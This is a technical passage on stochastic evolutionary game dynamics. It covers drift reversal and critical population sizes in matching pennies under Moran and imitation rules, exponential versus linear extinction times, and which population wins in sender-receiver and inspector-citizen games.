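Counted per generation, the selection part doesn't depend on population size, while the chance part falls as 1/N. For w = 0.3, the full integral gives:

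| Members of each population | Change in H from chance | Change in H from selection | Interior states where H falls on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.0112 | −0.0008 | None |
| 100 | +0.0011 | −0.0008 | 42% |
| 1,000 | +0.0001 | −0.0008 | 73% |
| 10,000 | +0.00001 | −0.0008 | 89% |

Even in large populations the inward pull is weak, since H has a total range of 0.0625.

### Why the rule has to divide by mean payoff

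Pairwise rules don't use the mean payoff, so selection is equally strong at x = 0.6 and x = 0.4. The Moran rule divides by mean fitness, which makes selection weaker where mean fitness is higher. With y = 0.7 and w = 0.3, males have a mean fitness of 0.724 at x = 0.6, where the spread of philanderers raises H, and 0.676 at x = 0.4, where it lowers H. The inward movement at x = 0.4 is therefore faster than the outward movement at x = 0.6, and the changes in H no longer cancel.

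The linearised Moran process also uses the mean payoff, but no population size reverses its drift. The mean payoff adds the same term, −wm/2, to both Φ₁⁺ and Φ₁⁻. This term cancels in Φ₁⁺ − Φ₁⁻, so the push of selection doesn't depend on the mean payoff. The mean payoff affects only how often a population changes, through Φ₁⁺ + Φ₁⁻ = 1 − wm. In the second population this sum is 1 + wm, so the two sums add up to 2, as under neutral evolution. H therefore again has the neutral drift at every state.

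The inward pull of the Moran rule is proportional to w², but the linearised version keeps only terms proportional to w. Making the approximation in the update rule therefore removes the reversal, while making it after calculating the drift preserves it.

The Fermi rule is nonlinear but doesn't produce a reversal either. Claussen concludes that a reversal requires both the mean payoff and a nonlinear dependence on it.

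Having both ingredients doesn't guarantee a reversal. In the Wright-Fisher process with fitness-proportional reproduction, H rises even without chance, and chance raises it further in finite populations, so the drift is outward at every population size.

The need for the mean payoff is specific to games like matching pennies, in which the standard replicator equation produces closed cycles. Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, applied the same method to rock-paper-scissors in a single population, where a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −s. If s is below 1, the standard equation already spirals inwards. The average drift under the local update is then

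⟨ΔH⟩ = 1/(20N²) − w(1 − s)/(420N),

where H is now minus the product of the three strategy shares. This drift turns inward above N_c = 21/(w(1 − s)), without any use of the mean payoff. With s = 0.8 and w = 0.45, the critical size is 233. Under the linearised Moran process it is about 469, because selection in that process is half as strong in their version.

The critical size in rock-paper-scissors grows as 1/w when selection weakens, compared with 1/w² in matching pennies. For s = 0.8 and w = 0.01, it is 10,500 under the local update, compared with almost 250,000 for matching pennies under the Moran rule. Under strong selection (w = 1), Claussen and Traulsen find a critical size of only 20 for the local update with payoffs for side-blotched lizards, whose males have three mating strategies that beat one another in a cycle.

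At s = 1, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all four rules, including the Moran rule, have the neutral average drift. Winners and losers in that game belong to the same population, so its mean payoff is always zero and its mean fitness never changes. Matching pennies is also zero-sum, but one population gains what the other loses.

### The simulations behind the result

Traulsen and colleagues averaged the change in H during a single update step over 10 million runs for each setting, with w = 0.3. Under the local update, H rose on average at every population size, and the increase approached zero as N grew. Under the Moran rule, H rose on average below a critical population size and fell above it. The critical size decreased as selection became stronger.

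The simulations needed many runs because the average drift is tiny compared with the typical change in a single step. With 100 members in each population and w = 0.3, the average drift under the Moran rule is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step, while H typically changes by about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per step, more than 300 times as much. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, too large to determine the sign of the drift. With 10 million runs, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

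The caption to their figure gives the decline under the local update as proportional to 1/N, whereas the formula 1/(18N²) falls as 1/N². The two agree if the caption counts the change per generation, which is 1/(9N). (Claussen's 2008 tutorial reprints the figure with a caption that says the Moran process spirals outwards when the change in H is negative. It should say inwards.)

Claussen also followed individual runs of the Moran process at w = 0.5. With 10,000 members in each population, the state spiralled inwards and H fell, much as the adjusted replicator equations predict. With 50, H fluctuated strongly and rose on average, and the process reached an edge after a few generations. The full integral gives a critical size of about 20 for this selection strength, so the smaller populations fixed quickly even though their average drift was inward. The simple formula gives 100, which would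 put the two runs on opposite sides of the critical size.

A longer comparison with 10,000 members in each population covers five orders of magnitude in time. Under the local update, H behaved like a random walk and the run ended at an edge. Under the Moran rule, H fell at first and then stayed close to its minimum because the inward pull damped the fluctuations.

### How much the critical size means

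Traulsen and colleagues draw too sharp a distinction when they describe the mixed equilibrium as unstable below the critical population size and stable above it, and when they write that no mixed population can persist below that size.

The drift depends on the state as well as on population size. By the formula above, H falls on average under the Moran rule only where

|(2x − 1)(2y − 1)| > (1 − w)/(w√N).

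At w = 0.3, the population size at which the drift reverses therefore varies widely with x and y. It is 14 individuals at x = y = 0.9 and about 850 at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7. Where x or y is exactly 1/2, the drift is outward at every finite size. This includes the equilibrium, where H is at its minimum and any change must raise it.

*Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* argues more generally that the flat average over all states hides where the drift is inward and where it is outward. Its clearest example is the hawk-dove game, a contest within one population. With the payoffs chosen there, evolution under the local update pushes the share of hawks, the aggressive players, towards one half. In a population of N individuals, chance dominates within about 1/√(2N) of that point, and selection dominates further away. With 50 individuals, the expected squared distance from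 one half therefore grows while the share of hawks is between 40% and 60%, and shrinks outside that range. With 200 individuals, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

Simulations of rock-paper-scissors in the same paper, with s = 0.5, showed the same pattern. Runs that started near the centre moved outwards and runs that started near an edge moved inwards, until both were at a similar distance from the centre. So a larger population settles, for a while, at a smaller typical distance from the equilibrium, rather than switching from avoiding it to approaching it.

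In matching pennies the state circles the equilibrium, so the average drift over a whole cycle is more informative than the drift at one point. If x and y swing between 0.4 and 0.6, the drift over a cycle at w = 0.3 turns inward only in populations above about 27,000, which is 200 times the critical size from the full integral. The full integral gives a smaller size because it weights all states equally, including many near the corners, where the inward pull is strongest. Large populations rarely visit those states.

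Weighting the states by how often the process visits them doesn't give a better threshold, because once the process has reached its quasi-stationary distribution, H stays almost constant on average. Its average drift is therefore close to zero for any population size.

The critical size also depends on using H to measure distance. Repeating the weak-selection calculation with the squared distance (x − 1/2)² + (y − 1/2)² gives 15/w² instead of 25/w², or 167 instead of 278 at w = 0.3. Claussen acknowledges that the transition is gradual and that one could define the critical size in many ways. The average drift has the advantage of being easy to calculate, even for games with many strategies, where simulating whole runs takes a lot of computation.

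Whatever the sign of the drift, every run ends in fixation at a corner, whether the population is above or below the critical size. Population size changes how long this takes.

Cremer and colleagues simulated the Moran process from the equilibrium at w = 0.5 with 100 members in each population, which is exactly the threshold of 25/w². After 100 generations, fewer than 0.1% of the runs had reached an edge, compared with about 96% expected under neutral evolution. The populations were thus far from a balance between inward and outward drift, which fits the full integral's much lower critical size of about 20.

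## Matching pennies under Moran updating: coexistence that lasts exponentially long

The average drift of H shows which way a step tends to go, but not how long the four strategies coexist. Cremer and colleagues calculated this time for the Moran rule by analysing the dynamics near the mixed equilibrium, where large populations spend most of their time. Selection pulls the state inwards only very weakly there, but the coexistence time still grows exponentially with N.

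### A pull that vanishes near the equilibrium

Let u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2 measure the distance from the equilibrium in each direction, and let k = w/(1 − w). The adjusted replicator equations then become

du/dt = kv(1 − 4u²)/(1 + 4kuv)
dv/dt = −ku(1 − 4v²)/(1 − 4kuv)

Close to the equilibrium u and v are small, so it is enough to keep terms up to third order:

du/dt ≈ kv − 4ku²v − 4k²uv²
dv/dt ≈ −ku + 4kuv² − 4k²u²v

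The linear terms, kv and −ku, rotate the state around the equilibrium without pulling it closer, because selection among males depends on the mix of females, not on the mix of males. A small surplus of philanderers therefore does not itself cause selection against philanderers.

To find the pull, write u = r cos θ and v = r sin θ, where r is now the distance from the equilibrium and not a fitness ratio. Since r² = u² + v²,

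r dr/dt = u du/dt + v dv/dt = 4kuv(v² − u²) − 8k²u²v².

Substituting uv = ½r² sin 2θ and v² − u² = −r² cos 2θ gives

dr/dt = −kr³ sin 4θ − k²r³(1 − cos 4θ).

The angle changes at a rate close to k, so one turn takes about 2π/k generations, or 6 at w = 0.5. Over a full turn, sin 4θ and cos 4θ both average zero. The first term only makes the path slightly squarer than a circle, and the second leaves a net inward pull:

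dr/dt = −k²r³.

Halving the distance makes this pull eight times weaker, so each halving of the swings takes four times as long as the one before.

The linear pull vanishes in every cyclic game between two populations with two strategies each, for the same reason as here. Cremer and colleagues argue that the cubic terms also point inwards in all such games, but they calculate these terms only for the symmetric payoffs of matching pennies.

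### One equation for the distance

At the equilibrium all fitnesses are equal, so the variance S₁ derived earlier is 2x(1 − x)/N = 1/(2N) per generation, and S₂ is the same. Cremer and colleagues treat the noise as constant at this value and average the motion over the angle, which leaves r as the only variable:

dr/dt = −k²r³ + 1/(4Nr) + noise with variance 1/(2N) per generation.

The term 1/(4Nr) comes from random sideways steps. A step of length s at right angles to the radius increases the distance from r to √(r² + s²), or about r + s²/(2r). This outward push balances the inward pull at r = (4Nk²)^(−1/4), which is 0.22 for w = 0.5 and N = 100.

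Several constants in the paper's preprint don't follow from its transition rates. Its general formula for the noise is right and agrees with the one Traulsen and colleagues derived for one population. But the radial equation has twice as much noise as this formula gives, and the error carries over into later formulas. The difference isn't due to time units, because the paper measures time in generations. In the table, R is the distance at which a strategy disappears, and d is a constant in the distribution below, not the payoff difference of the local update.

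| Quantity | Preprint | From the transition rates |
|---|---|---|
| Factor before the second derivative in the radial equation | 1/(2N) | 1/(4N) |
| d | Nk²/2 | Nk² |
| Density at the equilibrium | 2d/π^(3/2) | 2√d/π^(3/2) |
| Leading factor of the mean extinction time | (√π/2)NR² | NR² |

### A distribution with a flat top

Before a strategy disappears, the state settles into a quasi-stationary distribution. *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (2011) notes that a finite chain has exactly one such distribution if its mixed states can all reach one another and it doesn't move among them with a fixed period. To approximate it, Cremer and colleagues ignore the edges and look for the density ρ(r) at which the inward flow from selection equals the outward flow from noise:

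k²r³ρ = −(1/(4N)) dρ/dr.

The solution is

ρ(r) = (2√d/π^(3/2)) exp(−dr⁴), with d = Nk².

An ordinary stable equilibrium has a linear pull, dr/dt = −λr, and the same calculation gives the Gaussian density exp(−2Nλr²). The fourth power makes the top of the density much flatter and its sides steeper. If R is the distance at which each density has fallen to 1/e of its peak, the fourth-power density is still at 94% of its peak at R/2, compared with 78% for the Gaussian. At 2R it is at about a ten-millionth of its peak, compared with 2%.

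The width also shrinks more slowly as the populations grow, in proportion to N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2). The table compares the root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium at w = 0.5 with the distance for an ordinary stable point whose linear pull is set to give the same value at N = 100.

| Members of each population | Matching pennies | Ordinary stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
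| 10,000 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |

In simulations with N = 100 and w = 0.5, runs that started at the equilibrium had spread into this distribution after about 50 generations. The time to fill the plateau grows only as √N, because noise adds 1/N to the average of r² each generation, and that average only has to rise from zero to about 1/(k√N). Cremer and colleagues expect the time to be proportional to N, but that is how long noise takes to reach the edges.

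Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues studied the same game in *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020), with w = 0.3 and both populations updating in every step. They removed the edge states from the transition matrix and numerically calculated the quasi-stationary distribution as the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For N = 100 and N = 200, the top of the distribution has a crater at the equilibrium. Single runs circle along the crater's rim, whose radius shrinks as N^(−1/2), while the time for one turn barely depends on N.

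The crater forms because noise is strongest at the equilibrium, where x(1 − x) peaks, so the process leaves the centre slightly faster than it leaves the surrounding states. Including this effect, which the constant-noise approximation omits, changes the density near the equilibrium to roughly exp(4r² − Nk²r⁴), which has its maximum at r = √(2/(Nk²)). For w = 0.3 and N = 200, the rim lies at about 0.23 and is roughly 12% higher than the centre. For w = 0.5 and N = 100, the excess is only 4%, which is easy to miss in a simulation. The excess shrinks as 1/N, so the flat top predicted by the constant-noise approximation becomes accurate in large populations.

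Denisov and colleagues interpret the circling as a limit cycle created by noise, meaning a closed path that attracts nearby states. The constant period doesn't require a limit cycle, because the linear terms already rotate the state once every 2π/k generations at any population size and any small distance from the fixed point. The evidence for a preferred radius is the crater, which is shallow.

### The mean time to extinction

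Now let T(r) be the mean time until the state first reaches an absorbing distance R, starting from r. After a short time the state has moved, and the mean remaining time must have fallen by exactly the time that has passed. For the radial equation this means

(−k²r³ + 1/(4Nr)) T′ + (1/(4N)) T″ = −1,

with T(R) = 0 and no flow through r = 0. It is the continuous counterpart of the equations for mean fixation times on the grid. Integrating twice gives, for a start at the equilibrium,

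T = 4N ∫₀ᴿ (1/s) exp(ds⁴) [∫₀ˢ q exp(−dq⁴) dq] ds = NR² F(Nk²R⁴).

Here F is the series F(z) = 1 + 2z/9 + 4z²/75 + …, whose general term is (2z)ⁿ divided by (2n + 1) and by the product of all odd numbers up to 2n + 1. Without selection z is zero, F is 1, and T is NR², the time that noise alone needs to reach R. For large z, F is close to (√π/4) z^(−3/2) e^z, so

T ≈ (√π/4) exp(Nk²R⁴) / (k³R⁴√N).

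The mean time therefore grows as N^(−1/2) times an exponential in N.

Exponential growth also occurs without the unusual cubic pull. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) describes it for single populations with an ordinary stable mixture, where exact formulas exist. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) gives the general pattern, in which extinction times grow exponentially with N if the deterministic equations have a stable attractor, and as a power of N if they produce closed orbits. The growth is exponential because selection opposes the whole journey to the edge, and in matching pennies the pull is strongest far from the equilibrium.

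Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, found that changing a single payoff in rock-paper-scissors changes how the time until the first strategy disappears grows with N. When a loss subtracts less than a win adds, this time grows exponentially. When the two amounts are equal, it grows only as a power of N, as it does in matching pennies under imitation.

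A weak point of the calculation is its use of a Fokker-Planck equation to describe very rare events. Yu and Li (2017), in *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction*, distinguish extinction through typical fluctuations from extinction through rare events, depending on the type of equilibrium. For rare events, the WKB method gives a good approximation when noise is weak. The method expresses the probability of a state as an exponential in N and finds the most likely path to extinction. *Rare extinction events in cyclic predator-prey games* (2021) states more directly that Fokker-Planck equations don't capture such events.

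The problem grows with selection strength. Suppose 90% of females are fast and w = 0.5. Philanderers then have fitness 0.9 and faithful males 0.1, so any change in the male population is nine times as likely to favour philanderers. The exact calculation along a line uses the logarithm of these odds, 2.2, whereas the Fokker-Planck equation uses twice the difference between the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which is 1.6. At w = 0.05 the two values agree to within 0.1%, so the equation is reliable when selection is weak.

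When selection is weak, the growth rate can also be calculated without choosing R. The state follows a closed curve of constant H for many turns before it drifts to another. If we average the pull and the noise over each curve and integrate their ratio from the equilibrium to the edge, we get a mean time that grows as exp(0.155Nk²), apart from slower-growing factors. At w = 0.3, the exponent rises by 1 for every 35 members added to each population.

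### What the simulations confirm

Cremer and colleagues simulated the process at w = 0.5 and compared two results with their formulas. The distribution of the distance from the equilibrium followed an exp(−dr⁴) curve at several population sizes. This is good evidence for the fourth power, but not for the printed constants. With the printed normalisation, the total probability at N = 100 would be about 7 instead of 1, so the plotted curves must have used other constants or some rescaling.

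The mean extinction time grew exponentially with N. The formula matched it very well after two numbers were set, the exit radius R = 0.70 and an overall factor of 0.28 to account for the nonlinear terms that the approximation leaves out.

Points on the edges of the square lie at different distances from the centre, so the theory only implies that R should be between 0.5, the distance to the nearest point of an edge, and 0.71, the distance to a corner. For N = 100 and w = 0.5, the corrected formula gives about 500 generations with R = 0.5 and more than 10 billion with R = 0.71. The fit therefore confirms that the growth is exponential and that its rate falls within a fourfold range, but not a predicted value of the rate, because the rate came from the simulations.

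The fit also hid the error in the noise. The exponent is 0.12N with the printed d and R = 0.70, but it is the same with the corrected d and R = 0.59, which is also within the allowed range. With the corrected d, the factor of 0.28 becomes 0.35 if the fitted curve used the printed leading factor, or 0.20 if it used the correct integral. The formula therefore overestimates the time by a factor of about three in the first case and five in the second. In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, Schütt and Claussen found that the same approximation overestimated the time by a factor of about five.

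At N = 100, the fitted formula as printed gives a mean extinction time of about 23,000 generations. If extinction occurred at the corresponding constant rate from generation 50 onwards, 0.2% of runs would have reached an edge by generation 100, but fewer than 0.1% did in the simulations at the same N. An error of a factor of two can be hard to see when a fit is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

The rate of 0.12 agrees reasonably well with the weak-selection value of 0.155, given that w = 0.5 is the strongest selection the game allows. Denisov and colleagues provide more direct support for a quasi-stationary state, using a method with no adjustable parameters. The largest eigenvalue λ is the probability that a run in the quasi-stationary distribution survives one more round, so its mean lifetime is 1/(1 − λ) rounds. At w = 0.3, this lifetime agreed with the extinction time in their simulations,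 averaged over 100,000 runs from each mixed starting state.

### Why coexistence is already long at N = 100

The simulated populations had 100 members each, with w = 0.5. That size is well above the critical size of about 20 from the full integral, but the weak-selection formula gives a critical size of 100. The critical size is close to 25/k², and the exponent of the extinction time is proportional to Nk², so the calculations of critical size and extinction time place the start of long coexistence at similar population sizes. The table uses the fitted exponent of 0.12N to compare the mean extinction time with the time the same noise would take without any pull.

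| Members of each population | Exponent | Mean time relative to noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 2 times |
| 50 | 6 | 16 times |
| 100 | 12 | 1,900 times |
| 200 | 24 | 100 million times |

The mean fixation time changes smoothly through the critical size. The pull doubles it at about 20 members, and each additional member after that has a larger effect than the last. At 50 members, the fitted curve still gives a mean of only 50 to 100 generations, depending on the leading factor. This is consistent with Claussen's run with 50 members at the same w, which fixed quickly.

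### Payoffs that change with the seasons

The exponential times apply to constant payoffs. Denisov and colleagues also let one male payoff and one female payoff rise and fall by 0.5 in a cycle of about 63 generations, as a simple model of seasonal mating behaviour. In an infinite population this makes little difference, because the state follows a small loop near the equilibrium.

With changing payoffs, the mean extinction time in populations of 50, 100 and 200 was less than a tenth as long as with constant payoffs. The quasi-stationary distribution has two peaks that pass very close to the edges during each cycle, although the averages of x and y stay near 1/2 throughout. The changing payoffs regularly bring the population to states where a short run of chance events against selection is enough to eliminate a strategy, while constant payoffs require a long run.

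## Matching pennies under imitation: fixation in linear time, and why the slower population wins

Under the Moran rule, selection pulls matching pennies towards its mixed equilibrium, so coexistence lasts exponentially long. Under the local update and similar imitation rules, selection instead moves the state around a closed orbit, and only chance moves it from one orbit to another, so the time to fixation grows only in proportion to N. The population with more at stake usually loses.

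### Why closed orbits give no protection

When chance shifts the state to a neighbouring orbit, it stays on that orbit until the next random shift. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, describe the same behaviour in three species that beat one another in a cycle. The state does a random walk between orbits and eventually reaches one that passes so close to an edge that a small fluctuation eliminates a species.

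H rises on average by about 1/(18N²) per step, or 1/(9N) per generation. It has to rise by 1/16 for the populations to get from the equilibrium to an edge, so a first estimate of the time this takes is about 0.56N generations.

The local update allows a more exact argument. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is −H, falls on average by a fraction 2/N² per step, whatever the state and the selection strength. Its average over many runs therefore decays as e^(−4t/N), where t is in generations. Runs that have lost a strategy contribute zero to this average. The remaining runs settle into a quasi-stationary distribution, in which their average product stays constant, so the share of remaining runs must fall by the same fraction, 2/N², per step.

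A run that still has all four strategies therefore keeps them for another N²/2 steps on average, or N/4 generations. For N = 100 that is 25 generations at any selection strength, whereas the fitted formula for the Moran rule gave about 23,000 generations at w = 0.5.

*Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* reaches a similar result for three species in a symmetric cycle. It averages the noise over each orbit to get a single stochastic equation for the product of the three species' shares. That product changes on a time scale proportional to N, and the predicted extinction times agree very well with simulations of 1,500 individuals.

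Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016) give direct evidence of linear fixation time in matching pennies in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*. They interpret each population as the competing ideas in one player's mind, and use a rule equivalent to the local update. Random motion covers a distance proportional to √(t/N) in time t, so reaching an edge should take a time proportional to N, and their simulations confirm this. They then add memory loss, which favours whichever idea is currently rarer. This pulls the state towards the equilibrium, and the fixation time becomes approximately exponential in N.

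### A rule for copying winners

Vieira and Fontanari studied a different imitation rule in the coin-toss game, with N senders and N receivers. A sender who misleads the receiver earns b_s and otherwise loses c_s. A receiver who gets the right result earns b_r and otherwise loses c_r.

| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender lies** | b_s, −c_r | −c_s, b_r |
| **Sender tells the truth** | −c_s, b_r | b_s, −c_r |

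If all four numbers are 1, this is matching pennies, with liars and believers as the A-players. A sender's stake in each game, the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing, is b_s + c_s, and a receiver's is b_r + c_r.

In each step, a random sender and a random receiver play one round, then a second sender and receiver play another. Each member of the first pair compares its payoff with its counterpart's in the second pair. If the counterpart earned more, the member of the first pair copies the counterpart's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the larger of the two stakes.

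Each role has only two possible payoffs, so a payoff difference is either zero or the whole stake. A losing sender who compares itself with a winning one therefore always copies with the same probability, p_S, and a losing receiver with probability p_R. The role with the larger stake copies with certainty. In the other role the probability is the smaller stake divided by the larger one, so the whole process depends on the payoffs only through the stake ratio

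γ = (b_r + c_r)/(b_s + c_s).

When γ = 0.5, for example, a losing sender always copies a winning sender, while a losing receiver copies a winning receiver half the time.

The table gives the four transition probabilities for large N. The last column is an example with 60% liars, 70% believers and γ = 0.5.

| Change | Who copies whom | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more liar | A truth teller who met a believer copies a liar who met a believer | p_S x(1 − x) y² | 0.118 |
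| One fewer liar | A liar who met a disbeliever copies a truth teller who met a disbeliever | p_S x(1 − x)(1 − y)² | 0.022 |
| One more believer | A disbeliever who met a truth teller copies a believer who met a truth teller | p_R y(1 − y)(1 − x)² | 0.017 |
| One fewer believer | A believer who met a liar copies a disbeliever who met a liar | p_R y(1 − y) x² | 0.038 |

The squares appear because both senders (or both receivers) must meet the same type of opponent for the copier to have lost and its model to have won. In a finite population the two opponents must be different individuals, so the exact formula has Y(Y − 1)/(N(N − 1)) in place of y², where Y is the number of believers. The difference matters only in very small populations. With N = 2, the process cannot leave a state with one player of each type, because a liar and a truth teller who play different receivers always earn the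 same.

The two populations never change in the same step, because one member of the first pair has won its game and a winner has no one with a higher payoff to copy.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p_S x(1 − x)(2y − 1), so large populations follow the standard replicator equations. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) shows that the same holds in one population for any two-strategy game if players compare payoffs from single rounds and copy those who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

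### How the stakes shape the orbits

Vieira and Fontanari measure time in units of N steps, in which each individual gets one chance to copy on average. This is the closest counterpart to a generation here. In these units, the equations for large populations are

dx/dt = p_S x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
dy/dt = −p_R y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Since γ = p_R/p_S, the stake ratio is also the speed of the receivers relative to the senders. The quantity that stays constant along an orbit is

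C = [x(1 − x)]^γ y(1 − y),

which is −H when γ = 1. The orbits are symmetric at γ = 1 and stretched otherwise. The table shows three orbits that all start from 60% liars and 60% believers.

| γ | Share of liars ranges over | Share of believers ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (senders ten times as fast) | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 1 | 36% to 64% | 36% to 64% |
| 10 (receivers ten times as fast) | 40% to 60% | 20% to 80% |

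The faster population swings more widely because its opponents react slowly. Lying has the higher payoff for senders as long as most receivers are believers, so if the receivers change slowly, the senders have time to become nearly all liars.

Speed brings no advantage during the cycling, because each orbit is symmetric and each population wins half of its games on average over a full orbit. Any advantage must come from how the cycling ends.

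### A threshold at equal stakes

Vieira and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 100 to 800 players in each role. That many runs keep the standard error of each estimated probability below 0.002.

The mean fixation time grew linearly with N. When the time was divided by N and fitted with a + b/N at γ = 0.1, 1 and 4, the ratio approached a positive constant for each γ. Fixation was fastest at γ = 1, and the proposed explanation is that both roles copy winners with certainty there.

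The drift argument also works for this rule at γ = 1. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) falls on average by between 1/N and 2/N per generation, depending on the state. Once the runs have settled into their quasi-stationary distribution, all four strategies therefore coexist for another N/2 to N generations on average. A small orbit around the equilibrium takes 4π ≈ 12.6 generations, so for N = 100 this is about four to eight orbits.

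The final stage, after one population has fixed, is much shorter. If all senders lie, half the receivers believe, and p_R is 1, the believers disappear in about 5 generations for N = 100 and 7.5 for N = 1,000. The time grows only as ln N.

When both populations start evenly mixed, the stake ratio γ determines which is more likely to win. Neither has an advantage at γ = 1. The receivers win if the process ends with liars and disbelievers or with truth tellers and believers, and this is the more likely outcome when γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, the senders are more likely to win. The population with less at stake, which evolves more slowly, therefore has the advantage.

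The transition between the two outcomes becomes steeper as N grows. Vieira and Fontanari plotted the probabilities for all four population sizes against (γ − 1)N^0.2, and the curves coincided. They conclude that in the limit of infinite N the slower role always wins, however small the difference in speed.

### The faster population fixes first

Suppose all senders have become liars. Disbelievers then win every game and never copy anyone. A believer always loses, so it switches with probability p_R whenever it compares itself with a disbeliever. The number of believers can therefore only fall, and even a single disbeliever among 99 believers is certain to take over. The entry for gaining a believer in the table of transition probabilities has the factor (1 − x)², which is zero when all senders lie.

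All four edges are one-way in this sense, whereas under the Moran rule the state can move in both directions along an edge, and a favoured mutant may disappear. Under imitation, the population that fixes second always ends up with the better reply, so the receivers' chance of winning equals the chance that the senders fix first.

The faster population usually fixes first because the orbits pass closer to its edges. Its random changes are also more frequent. Berr and colleagues make a similar argument for three species using the outermost orbit, which comes within one individual of an edge. Adapting their argument to the sender-receiver game gives the closest distance to the receivers' edges for an orbit that comes within one sender of an edge. If γ is below 1, that distance is about (N/4)^(1−γ) receivers.

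| γ | N = 100 | N = 800 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The receivers can fix first only if roughly that many individuals in a row are eliminated by chance, and the probability of this falls quickly as the number grows. At γ = 0.5, the receivers almost never fix first in large populations, while at γ = 0.9 their probability of doing so falls only slowly with N.

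The formula depends on γ and N only through (1 − γ) ln(N/4), which suggests that the transition steepens in proportion to ln(N/4) and not as a power of N. The simulations can hardly distinguish the two, because between N = 100 and N = 800 the logarithm grows by a factor of 1.6 and N^0.2 by a factor of 1.5. Between N = 800 and N = 1,000,000, the factors would be 2.3 and 4.2. The argument is rough, but the exponent 0.2 may well hold only for the range of sizes that Vieira and Fontanari simulated. Logarithmic and power-law scaling give the same threshold at γ = 1 and the same winner in very large populations.

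Berr and colleagues found a "law of the weakest" in their three-species cycle. In large populations, the species that reproduces most slowly when it beats its victim almost always survives. With 10,000 individuals, the transition between one survivor and another was nearly a jump. But *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) notes that the law fails when more than three species compete in a cycle. Even with three species, a different rule applies in populations of fewer than about 20, where the species that takes part in the fewest interactions is the most likely to survive.

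### When it helps to start out rare

The starting point can also matter. Vieira and Fontanari started some simulations with half the senders lying but only 10% of the receivers believing. If the senders were much faster than the receivers, the populations usually fixed on truth telling and believing, even though believers were rare at the start.

When 90% of the receivers start as disbelievers, their disbelief soon leads all the fast senders to become truth tellers. In response, the receivers slowly become believers.

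This works only if the senders fix during the first half-turn. If a few liars survive until most receivers believe, lying is advantageous again, and the state moves to the opposite side of the orbit, where 90% of receivers believe. After a few turns, the state has been near both extremes, and the starting point no longer matters much.

The orbit formula shows when the liars survive the first half-turn. From this starting point, the smallest share of liars along the orbit is about 0.25 × 0.36^(1/γ). At γ = 0.1 this is 0.000009, so the expected number of liars falls below one unless there are more than 100,000 senders. At γ = 1 the share never falls below 10%.

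Setting the smallest number of liars to one gives γ ≈ 1.02/ln(N/4). Below this threshold, which is 0.32 for N = 100, 0.19 for N = 800 and 0.08 for a million, the liars should usually disappear in the first half-turn. This fits the simulations, where the region in which the rare strategy nearly always wins shrinks as 1/ln N. Vieira and Fontanari found the values of γ at which truth tellers and believers fix with probability 0.6 and 0.8, and fitted them with a/ln N + b/(ln N)². Expanding 1.02/ln(N/4) for large N gives two leading terms of the same form.

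The advantage of rare strategies therefore disappears as the populations grow to infinity, but so slowly that it could matter at any realistic size if the two populations evolve at very different speeds.

### What depends on the copying rule

Fixation time should grow linearly with N under every rule that produces closed orbits, including the local update and the Fermi rule. It doesn't under rules that pull the state inwards or push it outwards. For outward motion, *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* gives a time that grows only as ln N.

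In *Sophisticated imitation*, Hofbauer and Schlag show how much the details of copying can matter. They study two large populations that play matching pennies in discrete rounds. Individuals sometimes change strategy after observing a sample of outcomes in their own population. The mixed equilibrium is unstable, but if individuals observe more than one outcome, there is a rule under which play cycles close to it in the long run.

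The edges are one-way only if nobody ever copies a player who earned less. The local update allows such copying, so the population that fixes second can end up with the losing strategy, and the slower population wins less reliably. If the second population is evenly mixed when the first fixes, then with N = 100 it ends up with the losing strategy 27% of the time at w = 0.01, but almost never at w = 0.3.

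The players' use of single-round payoffs matters less. Nicole and colleagues show that under a linear rule such as the local update, single-round payoffs give the same transition probabilities as average payoffs. Fontanari warns that a nonlinear rule generally doesn't lead to the replicator equation. It still does in the sender-receiver game, because each role has only two payoffs, so the rule changes only the copying probabilities p_S and p_R. If the copying probability were the squared ratio of the payoff difference to the larger stake, for instance, the relative speed would be γ² instead of γ, and the threshold would still be at 1.

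The link between stakes and speed is less robust, because it depends on both roles dividing their payoff differences by the same number. If each role divided by its own stake, losers in both would copy winners with certainty, and the relative speed would be 1 for any payoffs. The same would happen under the kind of rule in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019), where individuals imitate whoever did better, regardless of by how much. The threshold therefore depends on relative speed, and stakes affect it only if individuals with more to gain also switch more readily.

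Ishikawa and Fontanari's follow-up applies the same copying rule to a second game, between inspectors and citizens. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, very high penalties nearly always led to the extinction of crime, although they don't change the equilibrium crime rate. A high penalty makes the citizens switch faster relative to the inspectors, and the orbit passes very close to the edge where nobody commits crimes. Once crime is gone, inspectors do best to stop inspecting.

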